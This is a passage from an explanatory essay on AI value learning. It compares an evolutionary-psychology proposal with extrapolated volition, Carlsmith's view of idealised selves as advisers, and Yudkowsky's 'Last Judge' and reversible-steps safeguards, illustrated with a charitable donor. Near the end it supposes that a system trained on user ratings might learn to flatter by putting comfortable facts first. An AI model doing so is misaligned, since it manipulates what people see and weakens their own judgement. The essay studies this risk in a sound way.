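*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, describes coherent extrapolated volition as too loosely defined and suggests telling AI systems that human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include what individuals want for themselves and the compromises that help groups cooperate, such as a sense of fairness. Evolutionary theory would also help identify mistakes, such as a taste for sugar, which served our ancestors well but now contributes to diabetes.

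This proposal has an advantage when people deceive themselves, because the AI would treat their accounts of themselves as evidence to explain, not as the definition of what it was looking for. However, the donor's concern for others and her wish for esteem could both be evolved preferences, and the theory gives no way to work out how many vaccinations her name on a clinic wall is worth. The proposal acknowledges that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes and are compatible with many different sets of goals.

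The science is also far from ready. The proposal concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories, which are easier to invent than to test, and it leaves most of the remaining research to AI systems. The unsettled dispute over whether self-deception is an adaptation shows how hard that research could be.

When evolved preferences seriously harm people and there is no easy fix, the proposal returns to something close to Yudkowsky's. AI systems would discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". The proposal therefore uses extrapolation in the cases where people are most at odds with their own impulses.

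### Advisers instead of judges

Carlsmith had leaned towards the view that a person's idealised self determines what is valuable for her, but he came to doubt that any one idealised self has that authority. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns, but he can't explain the appeal to the ordinary Joe. The ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe insists would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become so alien that his opinion no longer matters to the ordinary Joe.

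A person could trust whatever method of reflection they favour now, but their present views may conflict, and they could be wrong about methods of reflection too. They could instead trust the method that their idealised self would approve of, but many bad methods would pass this test, since successful brainwashing could produce someone who approves of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves which of their possible selves to listen to, and that they partly create their values by deciding. He treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person may consult and overrule. An AI system could follow this approach by telling the donor that she would probably keep giving if she read the report first, and stop if she read her bank records first, and then letting her decide what to make of that.

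The donor can still deceive herself by choosing the adviser she finds most flattering. She will listen to the version of herself who kept giving if she wants to think herself generous, and to the other if she wants an excuse to keep her money. But with both in front of her, she would find it harder to overlook the one she rejected.

### Small steps and outside checks

Even without a perfect method, defenders of extrapolation could run the reflection in several orders and under several sets of instructions, then act only on what the results have in common. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this approach, since none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks. The two versions of the donor disagree about whether to give at all, but neither wants to support a charity whose programmes don't work. A system could act on that shared preference without deciding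 which version is the real donor.

Agreement between simulations would mean less if they all started from the same flattering model of her, so defenders also propose outside checks. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. He worried that such a judge might reject real moral progress. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, even if he opposed slavery. The judge could also reject a correct result because it was unflattering. But the judge could only stop the AI, so a self-deceived judge couldn't impose a new plan.

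Another safeguard is to move slowly, in steps that people can reverse. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles it. This rule suits an AI system that helps a donor plan her giving, though Yudkowsky didn't apply it to a superintelligent AI granting dangerous wishes. The system could show the donor one document at a time, suggest trying a change for a few months, and then ask whether she wants to go back.

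An AI system that helps people reflect also chooses what they see first and how to describe it. People tend to prefer models that validate them, so a company that trained such a system on users' ratings might teach it to put comfortable facts first. A friend without a stake in the donor's giving could choose the order for her, or she could toss a coin. If she wanted to stop giving after reading her bank records, the system could cut her payments for a month instead of cancelling them, and ask her again once she had read the report.
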